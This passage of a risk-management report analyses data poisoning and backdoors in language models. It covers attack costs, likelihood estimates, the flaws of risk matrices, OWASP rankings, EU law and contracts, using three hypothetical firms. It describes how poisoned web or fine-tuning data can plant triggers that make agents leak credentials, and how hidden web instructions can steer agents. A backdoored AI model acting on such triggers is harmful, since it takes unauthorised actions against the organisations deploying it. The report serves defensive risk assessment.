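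Most of this calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who owns websites. They don't have to find pages that accept comments, and because they control the whole page, they can run it through publicly available filters and rewrite it until it passes. Leaving out the language check, the filters that Graf and colleagues used kept about 13.6 per cent of pages. At that rate, an attacker who rewrote nothing would need about 1,800 pages for 250 to survive, and 3.7 million for 500,000 to survive. The Pravda network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, so at least one propaganda operation already works at that scale. But the crawler would still have to collect the pages, and Common Crawl held only about 40,000 articles from the network's English-language site in late 2025.

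This calculation hardly matters for fine-tuning data. If organisation B copies posts from a housing forum for fine-tuning and keeps nine in ten, an attacker who needs 90 poisoned examples must write 100 posts.

### Arguments for a low score and a high one

The first argument for a low score is that attackers have a quicker option. Someone who wants C's cloud credentials can hide an instruction in a web page today and may find out within hours whether an agent followed it. A poisoner has to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release, and may never learn whether a filter removed the poison. The result also depends partly on luck, because success rates varied so much between Hu and colleagues' training runs, and a real attacker would get only the run the vendor released.

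Prompt injection, which still works, is therefore the better choice for most criminals. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every defence against it "lowers probability without reaching zero". The case for choosing prompt injection would weaken if vendors found a reliable defence. It is also weaker for intelligence services, which can wait years and may value a backdoor that leaves no suspicious instruction in the victim's logs.

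The argument for a higher score is that several barriers are lower than they look. A bigger training set gives little protection against simple backdoors, because the number of poisoned documents they need barely grows with the size of the set. Poisoned text is cheap to write, and anyone can publish it. If it misses one training run, it can stay online or in an archive and enter a later one.

Companies are also changing how they use models. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. Agents read more outside text, so they are exposed to more possible triggers and can act on those triggers. Each company that fine-tunes its own model also creates another small dataset that could be poisoned, often with fewer checks than a vendor would apply.

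The reasons for a low score fit Organisation A, the insurance broker, which rents a chatbot and has staff read what the chatbot writes. B's forum data is the clearest reason for a higher score. C's likelihood may be nearly as low as A's, but its possible loss is far larger, and that combination is the hardest to rank.

### Two risks with the same average

The usual way to compare a rare disaster with a common nuisance is by expected loss, the probability multiplied by the cost. Suppose C faces a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of losing £20 million through a poisoned agent, and a 50 per cent chance of losing £40,000 to invoice fraud:

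0.001 × £20,000,000 = £20,000 a year

0.5 × £40,000 = £20,000 a year

Average loss is a good guide only for an organisation that can survive the bad years. The risks are equal on average, but C could pay for the fraud out of a normal budget, whereas a £20 million loss might close the company.

The 0.1 per cent is also far less certain than the 50 per cent, which C could check against its own accounts. Here are two sets of invented estimates for the poisoned agent:

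| Link | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts it this year | 10% | 30% |
| Enough poison gets into the data | 10% | 30% |
| The behaviour survives | 50% | 90% |
| C uses the model | 20% | 25% |
| The trigger arises and causes harm | 10% | 50% |
| **All five** | **0.01%** | **1%** |

The two estimates differ by at most a factor of five on any one link, and the published evidence couldn't show that either is wrong. Yet the expected loss is £2,000 a year on the lower estimate and £200,000 on the higher, a 100-fold difference. Poisoning could therefore cost a tenth as much as invoice fraud or ten times as much.

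C would learn little about its risk by waiting to see whether an incident occurs. Even if the true chance were 1 per cent a year, C would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without an incident (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90).

### What a risk matrix does with this

A score on a five-by-five risk matrix doesn't show how uncertain the likelihood is. Suppose C scores likelihood as 1 for anything below 2 per cent a year and impact as 5 for any loss above £10 million. The poisoned agent then scores 1 × 5 = 5 whether the annual chance of poisoning is 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. If invoice fraud has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 2, it scores 8 and ranks above poisoning, even if poisoning has ten times the expected loss.

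Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that the mathematics of risk matrices can produce ranking errors. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Ratings also depend on subjective judgements, so two people may rank the same two risks in opposite orders.

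Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more likely risks tend to be milder. This can happen with a small matrix that rates a risk high if its chance is above 50 per cent and its loss is above £500,000, low if it is below both thresholds, and medium otherwise.

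| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely and mild | 60% | £150,000 | £90,000 | Medium |
| In between | 40% | £350,000 | £140,000 | Low |
| Unlikely and severe | 15% | £600,000 | £90,000 | Medium |

The risk with the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating, so a manager who followed the matrix would deal with it last.

Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that this pattern is common in practice, since many situations mix likely, minor risks with unlikely, severe ones. A cybersecurity risk register usually contains both kinds. It may list phishing emails and lost laptops, which are common and do little damage, alongside a poisoned model, which is unlikely but severe.

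Centring bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, adds to the problem. A review of 30 petroleum-engineering papers that used matrices, summarised in the industry journal JPT, lists it among the known flaws. If someone enters a likelihood of 2 because 1 looks complacent, the score doubles from 5 to 10 without any new evidence.

Practitioners have defended risk matrices. Julian Talbot, who writes about risk management, stresses that Cox recommended using them with caution, not abandoning them. He also says that the one table of consequences in Cox's paper is poorly defined, and that the paper groups probabilities without defining each likelihood level. Both points are fair. Better definitions would reduce disagreements between scorers, and a matrix is still a quick way to start a discussion. But definitions alone don't help with poisoning if the bottom band runs from zero to 2 per cent,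 because all the plausible estimates fall inside it.

### Ranges, scenarios and tails

One way to fix the matrix is to change its likelihood scale. In the UK's National Risk Register, each band covers probabilities five times higher than the band below. Three of the bands, for example, are 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent and 5 to 25 per cent. This separates some of the rare risks that an ordinary scale groups together, although risks of 0.01 and 0.1 per cent would still share the bottom band.

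If a register uses such bands for both likelihood and impact, it should add the two scores and not multiply them, because:

log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

The National Risk Register also scores a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but believable version of the event. This prevents the common mistake of combining the likelihood of a mild incident with the impact of a disaster. C might choose a scenario in which a backdoored agent leaks credentials for the live payment system. It would then estimate the likelihood of that scenario, not the likelihood that any model it uses has been poisoned.

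Another approach is to record a range instead of a single score. C could write "0.01 to 1 per cent a year, £2 million to £20 million", which would show readers how little anyone knows. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative methods and describes plans for a tool based on attack trees, diagrams that split an attack into the steps it requires. The five-link chain is an attack tree with one branch. Such a tool can't improve the estimates entered into it, but it can show which of them matter most. In C's case, the widest disagreement is over whether the trigger arises and causes harm, which C can investigate by checking what its agents read and what they are allowed to do.

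Tail measures look only at the worst outcomes. The best known, value at risk, is the loss that an organisation would exceed in only a small share of years, such as 1 per cent. It fails here: a 0.1 per cent chance of losing £20 million has a value at risk of zero at that level, because the loss happens in fewer than 1 per cent of years. Expected shortfall does better by averaging the losses across the whole of the worst 1 per cent of years. With a 0.1 per cent chance, a tenth of those years contain the £20 million loss:

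0.1 × £20,000,000 = £2,000,000

The expected shortfall for invoice fraud is £40,000, because each of its worst years costs that much. Expected shortfall therefore separates the two risks even though their average losses are equal. Poisoning ranks first across the whole range of estimates, with a figure of £200,000 at a 0.01 per cent chance and £20 million at 1 per cent. The ranking depends, however, on how many years count as the worst. Over the worst 10 per cent, the figure for poisoning at a 0.01 per cent chance is only £20,000, which is lower than the figure for fraud.

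An organisation can also spend less time on the score. Wolters Kluwer, an information-services company, argues that the hours people spend debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical controls work. This approach suits poisoning because a control such as blocking downloads from unapproved addresses is worth having at either end of C's range. That control also works against prompt injection, which C is more likely to face. However, C still has to rank its risks to decide which controls to pay for first.

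### When many firms use the same model

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several things at once. A backdoor in a popular model could be such a fault, and one company's risk register wouldn't show it.

If 1,000 companies each have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of losing £20 million, and the losses are independent, an average of one company a year suffers a loss, and the chance of more than five doing so in the same year is about 0.06 per cent. If all 1,000 instead use one model with the same backdoor, and any trigger would reach them all at once, then on average they lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and £20 billion between them in the other. The average combined loss is £20 million a year in both cases, and every company's risk register contains the same entry. But a £20 billion loss in one year might bankrupt an insurer that could easily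 cover the independent losses.

A common cause also makes a backup less useful. If C keeps a second model with its own independent 0.1 per cent chance of being poisoned, the chance that both are poisoned is one in a million. If instead a tenth of all poisonings affect both models, perhaps because both vendors trained on the same web pages, the chance is:

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

That is still small, but it is a hundred times the figure that C would get by treating the models as unrelated.

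### How security practitioners rank it

OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications is the most familiar ranking of these risks, and poisoning has dropped one place in each new edition. It was third in 2023, as "Training Data Poisoning", and fourth in 2025, as "Data and Model Poisoning". OWASP (2026) announced updated rankings for the August 2026 edition without printing the order, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists poisoning fifth, with the official label LLM05:2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the same order.

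The fall is weak evidence that poisoning has become less likely. In 2026, excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs) rose from sixth to third and pushed the two entries below it down one place each. Poisoning kept its position relative to the other entries that had been near it. The category has also broadened. The 2025 entry covered tampering with models as well as data, and according to Invicti the 2026 entry also covers subverting fine-tuning.

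Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. A vote on how much practitioners worried about each risk counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and how often the risk appeared in these records counted for one-quarter. The ranking doesn't measure the probability that a particular company will suffer an attack, or what an attack would cost.

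The two sources disagreed sharply in places. Prompt injection ranked first overall but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked low in the vote but had many incidents.

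A low incident count for poisoning would probably mean either that attackers seldom try it or that victims record the damage as an ordinary model error or break-in. Strong defences are an unlikely explanation, because few deploying organisations do anything specific to prevent poisoning. A vulnerability database can't show whether attacks are rare or misrecorded, and misrecording would leave the risk underrated in both the vote and the incident data.

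## Who is responsible, the AI vendor or the deploying organisation?

Responsibility for prevention is fairly easy to divide, since the AI vendor is best placed to keep poisoned data out of a model and the deploying organisation to limit what a poisoned model can do. It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when both have taken reasonable care. European Union law mentions poisoning by name but leaves much of that loss with the deploying organisation.

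### What each side controls

Only the vendor can inspect the pretraining data, choose its sources and filter it. Organisation A, the insurance broker, couldn't do this on any budget. But the vendor doesn't know which credentials give access to the live payment system at Organisation C, the payments company. C decides whether its coding agents hold those credentials, and can revoke them in an afternoon.

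A duty should arguably fall on whoever has the control needed to carry it out, because giving it to anyone else prevents no harm and only settles who gets the blame. This division also costs less. Suppose that screening a training set costs £10 million and that 1,000 companies use the resulting model. The vendor can screen the data once, at £10,000 per customer. If every customer could somehow obtain the data and screened it separately, they would spend £10 billion in total. Customers can manage permissions at lower cost than the vendor, which would have to learn the internal systems of 1,000 companies.

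Neither side has complete control, though. A vendor can filter its web text carefully and still miss 250 poisoned documents written as ordinary prose. If the law required only reasonable precautions, a vendor that took them would owe nothing, and the poisoned model's victims would bear the loss. The law could instead make the vendor pay however careful it was. The vendor would then sometimes pay for an attack that nobody could have found, but it could spread the cost over all its customers through its prices.

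Permissions also protect some customers more than others. Customer C can stop an agent from reaching the payment system, but customer A's chatbot only writes text, so A has very little to restrict. A depends on the vendor's work and on its own staff reading the chatbot's output carefully.

### The customer can't check the vendor's work

One objection is that a vendor's duty to screen its training data is worth little if customers can't tell whether it has done so. Careful and careless vendors will both say that they filter their data, and their models will probably pass the same tests. Customers would then have no reason to pay more for the careful vendor's model, and that vendor would earn nothing from the £10 million it spent on screening.

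The objection is correct about the incentives, but that doesn't justify moving the duty to the customer. A would be no better at vetting training data if the law made it responsible. The objection does support giving somebody the means to check, such as a regulator who can demand documents or a court that can order a vendor to disclose them. It also means that customers should set permissions as if the vendor's assurances might be wrong. C shouldn't treat a vendor's certificate as a reason to give an agent wider access.

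Splitting the duties risks leaving each side relying on the other. The vendor may assume that customers review what the model writes, while customers assume that the vendor's tests would have caught anything serious. Writing down who has which duty makes such gaps easier to see.

### Dividing the duties between A, B and C

This allocation follows ability. The law doesn't require all of it.

| Duty | Organisation A (rents a chatbot) | Organisation B (fine-tunes an open-weight model) | Organisation C (runs coding agents) |
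|---|---|---|---|
| Data vetting | Vendor | Original developer for pretraining data; B for forum posts and customer questions | Vendor, including any recorded agent sessions used in training |
| Testing | Vendor tests the model; A tries it on its own policies | B scans the downloaded model and tests the fine-tuned one | Vendor tests the model; C tests its agents in the software its staff use |
| Disclosure | Vendor informs A; A informs affected clients | Developer describes its training data; B tells letting agencies what it added | Vendor informs C; C informs affected customers and authorities |
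| Permissions | A, though there is little to restrict | B, when it designs the product | C |
| Monitoring | A checks letters; vendor looks for patterns across customers | B reviews logs; agencies report errors | C logs and reviews commands |
| Incident response | Vendor repairs or withdraws the model; A rechecks old letters | B withdraws the model, retrains it and traces bad answers | C stops the agents and cancels credentials; vendor repairs the model |

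B, which sells software to letting agents, has the most responsibilities because fine-tuning makes it a developer as well as a customer. The original developer can't vet forum posts that B collected later, and the letting agencies can't see them. B should therefore record where each example came from and which version of its model trained on it. If someone finds a false rule about notice periods, B can tell the agencies which answers to recheck.

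Fine-tuning also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a bad answer. B can start by keeping the original model and asking it the same question. If the original answers correctly, the fine-tuning data is the more likely cause, but this isn't proof. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data made a backdoor from pretraining much more effective, so a fault in the original model may appear only after B has fine-tuned it.

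### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or model and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU. According to *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, an article by the British law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, it applies to a UK company whose service to EU clients uses an AI system's output.

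*Article 15* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model therefore has to consider poisoning in that model as well as in its own data.

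The article requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, so a compliant system could still be poisoned. It also requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, but an accurate model can have a backdoor. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings both in this article and in the security rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

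High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Drafting letters, answering questions about housing law and writing code are probably not high-risk uses, so Article 15 would probably not apply to A, B or C as they now operate. It could apply if they changed what they do. For example, if B's software began to score prospective tenants' credit, B would need measures against poisoning.

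Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the deployer's own duties for high-risk systems. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, so far as they control them. Six months is a short time in which to discover a backdoor. An insurer might find out years later that a backdoored model had been mispricing certain policies, and by then the logs could be gone.

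### What model vendors must disclose

Companies that pretrain large language models are subject to separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, they must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must also give documentation to companies that build the model into AI systems. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this documentation covers the type and provenance of the training data and how the vendor curated it.

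Those rules help the three organisations to different degrees. A only uses a finished chatbot, so it can read the public summary but has no right to the fuller documentation. C could be entitled to the documentation if it builds its own agents around a vendor's model. B may get less than C because the Act exempts many free and open-source models from the documentation duty, though the developer of B's model would still have to publish the summary.

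Neither document would reveal a backdoor. A summary might show that a vendor used Common Crawl, but it can't show that 250 of the pages were poisoned if the vendor doesn't know. The documents are more useful for comparing vendors, because a vendor that can explain how it handles user comments has at least thought about them.

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations falls into this category. Unlike Article 15, neither Article 53 nor Article 55 mentions poisoning.

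Vendors can follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply. Its security chapter covers insider risks and unauthorised access, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Such measures could stop an employee from altering a dataset, but they wouldn't stop someone from posting text on a public website.

### When a customer becomes a provider

A customer can take on a provider's duties under the AI Act without pretraining anything. Article 25 gives three ways in which this happens:

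- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If a letting agency bought B's housing-law assistant and used it to score tenants' credit, the change of purpose could make the agency the provider. B would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to help the agency. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, that help includes technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. B can avoid this obligation by stating clearly in its terms that customers must not turn its assistant into a high-risk system, which can leave a customer without the information it would need to investigate poisoning.

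Another part of Article 25 may restore some of it. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This applies even to vendors that forbid high-risk use. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A developer whose model thousands of strangers have downloaded could probably agree terms with each of them only through the licence. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on these responsibilities. Since the July amendments, the Act also lists a breach of either duty as grounds for a fine.

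The rule is different for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes one becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and new data.

B will never come close. Suppose that the original model trained on 10 trillion tokens and B adds 40,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. If the computing power per token is the same, B has used:

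20,000,000 / 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.0002 per cent

The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is unrelated to poisoning. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and that would be a tiny part of B's data. B can therefore introduce a serious fault without taking on any of a model provider's duties. B is still the provider of the product it sells, but Article 15 applies only if that product is high-risk.

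The July amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The table includes the new Product Liability Directive, a separate law on compensation.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for breaching those duties |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products marketed from this date |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 to comply |
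| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 and other high-risk rules, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

High-risk systems on the market before the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A system may satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

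### Compensation for people harmed by a poisoned model

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate an injured person for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless, whereas Article 15 requires effort rather than a result. The directive counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

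A weakness in cybersecurity can make a product defective. The manufacturer is no less liable if a third party helped cause the damage, for example by exploiting that weakness. So if a backdoor made an AI medical assistant recommend a dangerous dose, its vendor couldn't avoid liability by blaming the attacker.

The patient would normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. An outsider could hardly do that for a backdoor. Under the directive, however, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence if the patient presents a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, once the patient shows that it is likely. The vendor can then try to rebut the presumption.

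The vendor's best defence would probably be that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test under the directive is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the vendor itself knew. A case about a backdoor could therefore depend on the state of detection research. The defence looks weak if a published scanner would have found the trigger, and much stronger if the trigger was an ordinary phrase known only to the attacker.

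Countries may also restrict this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it for most products. People harmed by the same poisoned model might therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany. Less than four months before the December deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law.

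However, the directive covers few of the losses that A, B and C are likely to cause or suffer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those of A's client who discovers too late that a policy excludes flooding, or of the letting agencies that sent out flawed notices. The agencies are usually companies, so they couldn't claim anyway. C couldn't claim for stolen money or deleted business files. Someone might have a claim if a poisoned agent deleted their family photographs, but probably not if a free backup existed.

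B may also be liable as a manufacturer if its product injures someone, because a company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. B could escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't affect, but full fine-tuning usually changes parameters throughout the model, so B would struggle to identify such a part. It would have a better argument if it had added an adapter and left the original parameters unchanged. Even that might fail, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it builds into its product.

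The injured person can claim the full amount from either B or the maker of the defective component, and whoever pays can then pursue the other. But the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so if B's base model came from volunteers, B might have nobody to pursue.

### Official guidance asks for certificates

Government guidance goes further than the AI Act on what customers should demand, but it is voluntary. The joint guidance of May 2025, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, advises developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) to give assurances about their data and sources, and to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. The agencies advise customers to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate and to be cautious about any model that comes without assurances.

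The word "known" makes it possible for a vendor to sign the certificate, but it also makes the certificate weaker, because a vendor that never looked for poison could sign as honestly as one that spent millions looking. The certificate would be more informative if it also described what the vendor had checked and how. The agencies also want developers to track the data behind each line of related models, which would help B find out whether a problem in another model affects its own.

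The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. It gives data poisoning as one reason AI needs security rules beyond those for ordinary software. The government intended the code to feed into a global standard for baseline security requirements from ETSI, a European standards body. In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework offers a general method for assessing risks, and the joint guidance recommends it for regular data security reviews.

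Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Existing regulators apply five broad principles, including safety, security and accountability, in their own fields, as Penningtons Manches Cooper explain. A British customer that wants a specific promise about training data therefore has to get it into the contract.

### What a contract can and can't do

The firm recommends that AI buyers seek contract terms including warranties about data integrity, rights to audit or request documents, deadlines for reporting incidents and a clear allocation of liability. It argues that prevention through contracts and internal controls is more realistic than cleaning up afterwards. That is a good reason to ask for these terms, though some will help much more than others.

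A warranty that the training data contains no poison would be useful, but no vendor that trains on the open web could honestly give one. A vendor could promise that it knows of no poison, but the data might still contain some it hasn't found. It could instead promise particular practices, such as keeping records of its sources, filtering user comments separately and testing each release for backdoors. A customer can ask for documents that show whether the vendor did these things.

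A right to audit the vendor is of limited use to a small broker. Its auditors could not read 11 trillion tokens of training data, and a large vendor is unlikely to give them access to its systems. An independent auditor could instead examine the vendor's procedures once and share the report with every customer.

The most useful contract term for a small customer is probably one that requires the vendor to report incidents quickly, because this takes the vendor little effort and lets the customer act. The notice should identify the affected versions of the model and, if possible, the trigger, so that the customer can search its logs. Vendors may have a good reason to withhold the trigger for a time, since publishing it would let other criminals use the backdoor against customers still running those versions. The contract should also state when the time limit for giving notice starts. If it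 starts only when the vendor has confirmed an attack, customers could wait months while the investigation continues.

Penningtons Manches Cooper also list model updates among the ways poisoned data can get in, because an update may bring new data sources. A customer could ask for notice before each update and time to repeat its own tests.

Liability caps decide how much any of these promises is worth. Business software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over a year. Suppose A pays $30,000 a year for its chatbot and loses $200,000 because the model omits exclusions from policy summaries. With such a cap, A could recover at most:

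$30,000 / $200,000 = 15 per cent

If C paid £400,000 a year and lost £20 million, it would recover at most 2 per cent. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, which could reduce the figure further. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher cap for security failures. Others should assume they will bear most of a large loss themselves, whatever the vendor has promised.

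A contractual cap on liability doesn't bind an injured individual, because the Product Liability Directive forbids contracts from limiting those claims. A vendor might have to compensate a patient in full while owing very little to the hospital that bought the model. The hospital also couldn't rely on the directive's rules on evidence if it sued for its own losses. Its contract should require the vendor to keep training records and old versions of the model, and to give investigators what they need. Without this evidence, the hospital may be unable to show that poisoning was the cause.

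## Should it be in a risk register, and what should the entry say?

Organisations that train or fine-tune models should give poisoning its own entry in the risk register. Those that only use a vendor's model should usually name it as a cause within a broader entry, and some can leave it out. A separate entry is worth having only if it prompts action that no other entry already requires.

### The case for leaving it out

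The main argument against an entry is that most organisations can't prevent poisoning. Google's *Risks*, a guide that matches AI security risks to the people who can reduce them, assigns data poisoning to "model creators" alone. A customer can't filter its vendor's training data, so its entry might describe a concern without listing any action to address it.

Every extra entry also leaves less time for the others. A committee that spends two hours a quarter on 60 entries has two minutes for each. Discussing an attack that nobody has confirmed in a leading vendor's model takes time away from risks such as stolen passwords.

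Organisation C, the payments company, can't prevent the model from being poisoned, but it can limit what a poisoned agent does. Google assigns the risk of "rogue actions", meaning unintended actions by an agent, to the companies that build products on a model, and includes poisoning among the causes.

The point about attention is harder to answer, because an entry that changes nobody's behaviour does waste two minutes of the committee's time. Quinn and colleagues want every part of an organisation to apply the same threshold for leaving out small risks. A company that leaves poisoning out should write down why, and what would lead it to reconsider. They also recommend archiving risks that no longer matter and checking the archive for any that have returned, so the company could keep its note in that archive.

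### The case for a separate entry

A rare, severe risk can be overlooked when it is recorded as part of a broader one. An entry called "third-party AI" might cover outages, price rises, data leaks and poisoning with one score and one owner, who will probably spend most of their time on outages. A separate entry makes someone estimate the risk of poisoning and choose controls for it. CDDO's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* tells UK government teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem".

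That advice is about looking for risks, though, and doesn't mean that each one needs its own line in the register. Quinn and colleagues warn about availability bias, the habit of focusing on threats that come easily to mind, and about following trends without analysing the organisation's own threats. A hidden backdoor is more memorable than a badly configured account, so it may get more attention than it deserves.

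A separate entry can also duplicate work. If C uses the same controls against poisoning and prompt injection, two entries may have two owners who each assume the other runs the controls.

The argument is much stronger for Organisation B, which fine-tunes a model on housing forums. Checking forum posts before training does not stop prompt injection, and only B can do that checking.

### The case for naming it in a broader entry

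If one of C's agents sends credentials to a stranger, C won't know at first whether the cause was a poisoned model, a hidden instruction or a tampered software package. The loss and most of the controls are the same in each case, so C can describe the event once in its risk register and list the causes.

This also makes the likelihood easier to score. The earlier estimates of C's yearly chance of harm from poisoning ran from 0.01 to 1 per cent, too wide a range to rank. Suppose that prompt injection has a 10 per cent chance of causing the same event, independently of poisoning. The combined chance is then:

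1 − 0.9 × 0.9999 ≈ 10.0 per cent, using the lower estimate

1 − 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 10.9 per cent, using the higher one

C would give both figures the same score, so it can rank the event without settling how likely poisoning is.

The drawback is that the owner may forget a cause that barely affects the score. If C found a reliable defence against prompt injection, it might close the entry, even though the defence would not protect against a backdoor. The entry should therefore give poisoning its own likelihood range and list any control needed only for poisoning, such as a tested replacement model from a different pretraining run.

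### A rule based on exposure

Four questions are enough to choose between these options:

- Does the organisation train or fine-tune a model?
- Do its models act, or answer customers, without anyone reviewing the result?
- Could a wrong output cause serious harm, such as an injury or a loss too big for the normal budget?
- Could the organisation change models quickly?

| Answers | What to put in the register |
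|---|---|
| It trains or fine-tunes | A separate entry for the data it adds, with the original developer's data as a named cause in the entry on suppliers |
| It doesn't, but its models work without review or a wrong output could cause serious harm | A named cause in the entry for that harm |
| None of these, but it couldn't change models quickly | A named cause in the entry on dependence on suppliers |
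| None of these, and it could change models quickly | No entry, but a dated note of the decision |

Training comes first because an organisation that trains a model has duties that nobody else can carry out. Unreviewed action and serious harm raise the possible loss, but the controls for them also work against causes other than poisoning. Slow replacement matters because a bad model does more damage the longer it stays in use.

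A florist that uses a chatbot to draft social media posts, and reads them before publishing, needs no entry. Organisation A, the insurance broker, also has staff who read the output, but a missing exclusion could leave a client uninsured. A should therefore name poisoning as a cause. C should do the same because its agents act without review. B needs a separate entry.

Google's *Risk Self Assessment* works similarly. An organisation answers questions about its practices, including whether it builds or deploys agents, and receives a list of relevant risks, which can include data poisoning.

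### What OWASP and NIST advise

OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide separate from its Top 10, sets out ten steps for managing AI security risks. Applied to poisoning, the main ones are:

1. **Identify the risk.** The guide asks who trains or fine-tunes the model. If a supplier does, the customer should choose the supplier carefully and make sure it has received the genuine model. An organisation that does its own training must protect the data itself.
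2. **Estimate likelihood and impact.** This includes asking who would gain from an attack, such as a competitor or a disgruntled employee.
3. **Choose a response and record it in the register.**
4. **Assign responsibility.** Where a supplier shares the work, the two sides can use a responsibility matrix, a table showing who does what.
5. **Verify that other organisations are doing their part.**
6. **Select controls**, starting with the highest risks and then the cheapest measures.
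7. **Accept what remains, and keep reassessing it.**

OWASP treats manipulation of a model's behaviour as a threat to every organisation that uses AI, even if some later accept the risk. Whatever their risk registers contain, all of these organisations, including the florist, therefore need an inventory of their AI and a way to limit harm from unwanted behaviour, such as human oversight.

Verification is the hardest step for a customer. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, OWASP gives the customer three choices: accept the risk, add its own protection, or do without the supplier. A could keep using such a supplier's chatbot if it checked every summary against the policy. C would have more reason to look for another supplier.

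In their NIST guidance, Quinn and colleagues recommend keeping the register short and putting assumptions, detailed plans and the names of those involved in a linked risk detail record. This suits poisoning, because explaining a likelihood range takes more space than stating it.

They also recommend considering failures that could happen together. If a website and a help desk could go down at once, for example, that may deserve its own entry. A company that uses one model for customer service and coding would lose both if it had to withdraw the model.

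They also suggest a risk reserve, which is money or staff time set aside in case the event happens. An organisation might reserve enough to pay for rechecking a year of old letters. It can release the money if the risk falls to an acceptable level.

### How published registers score it

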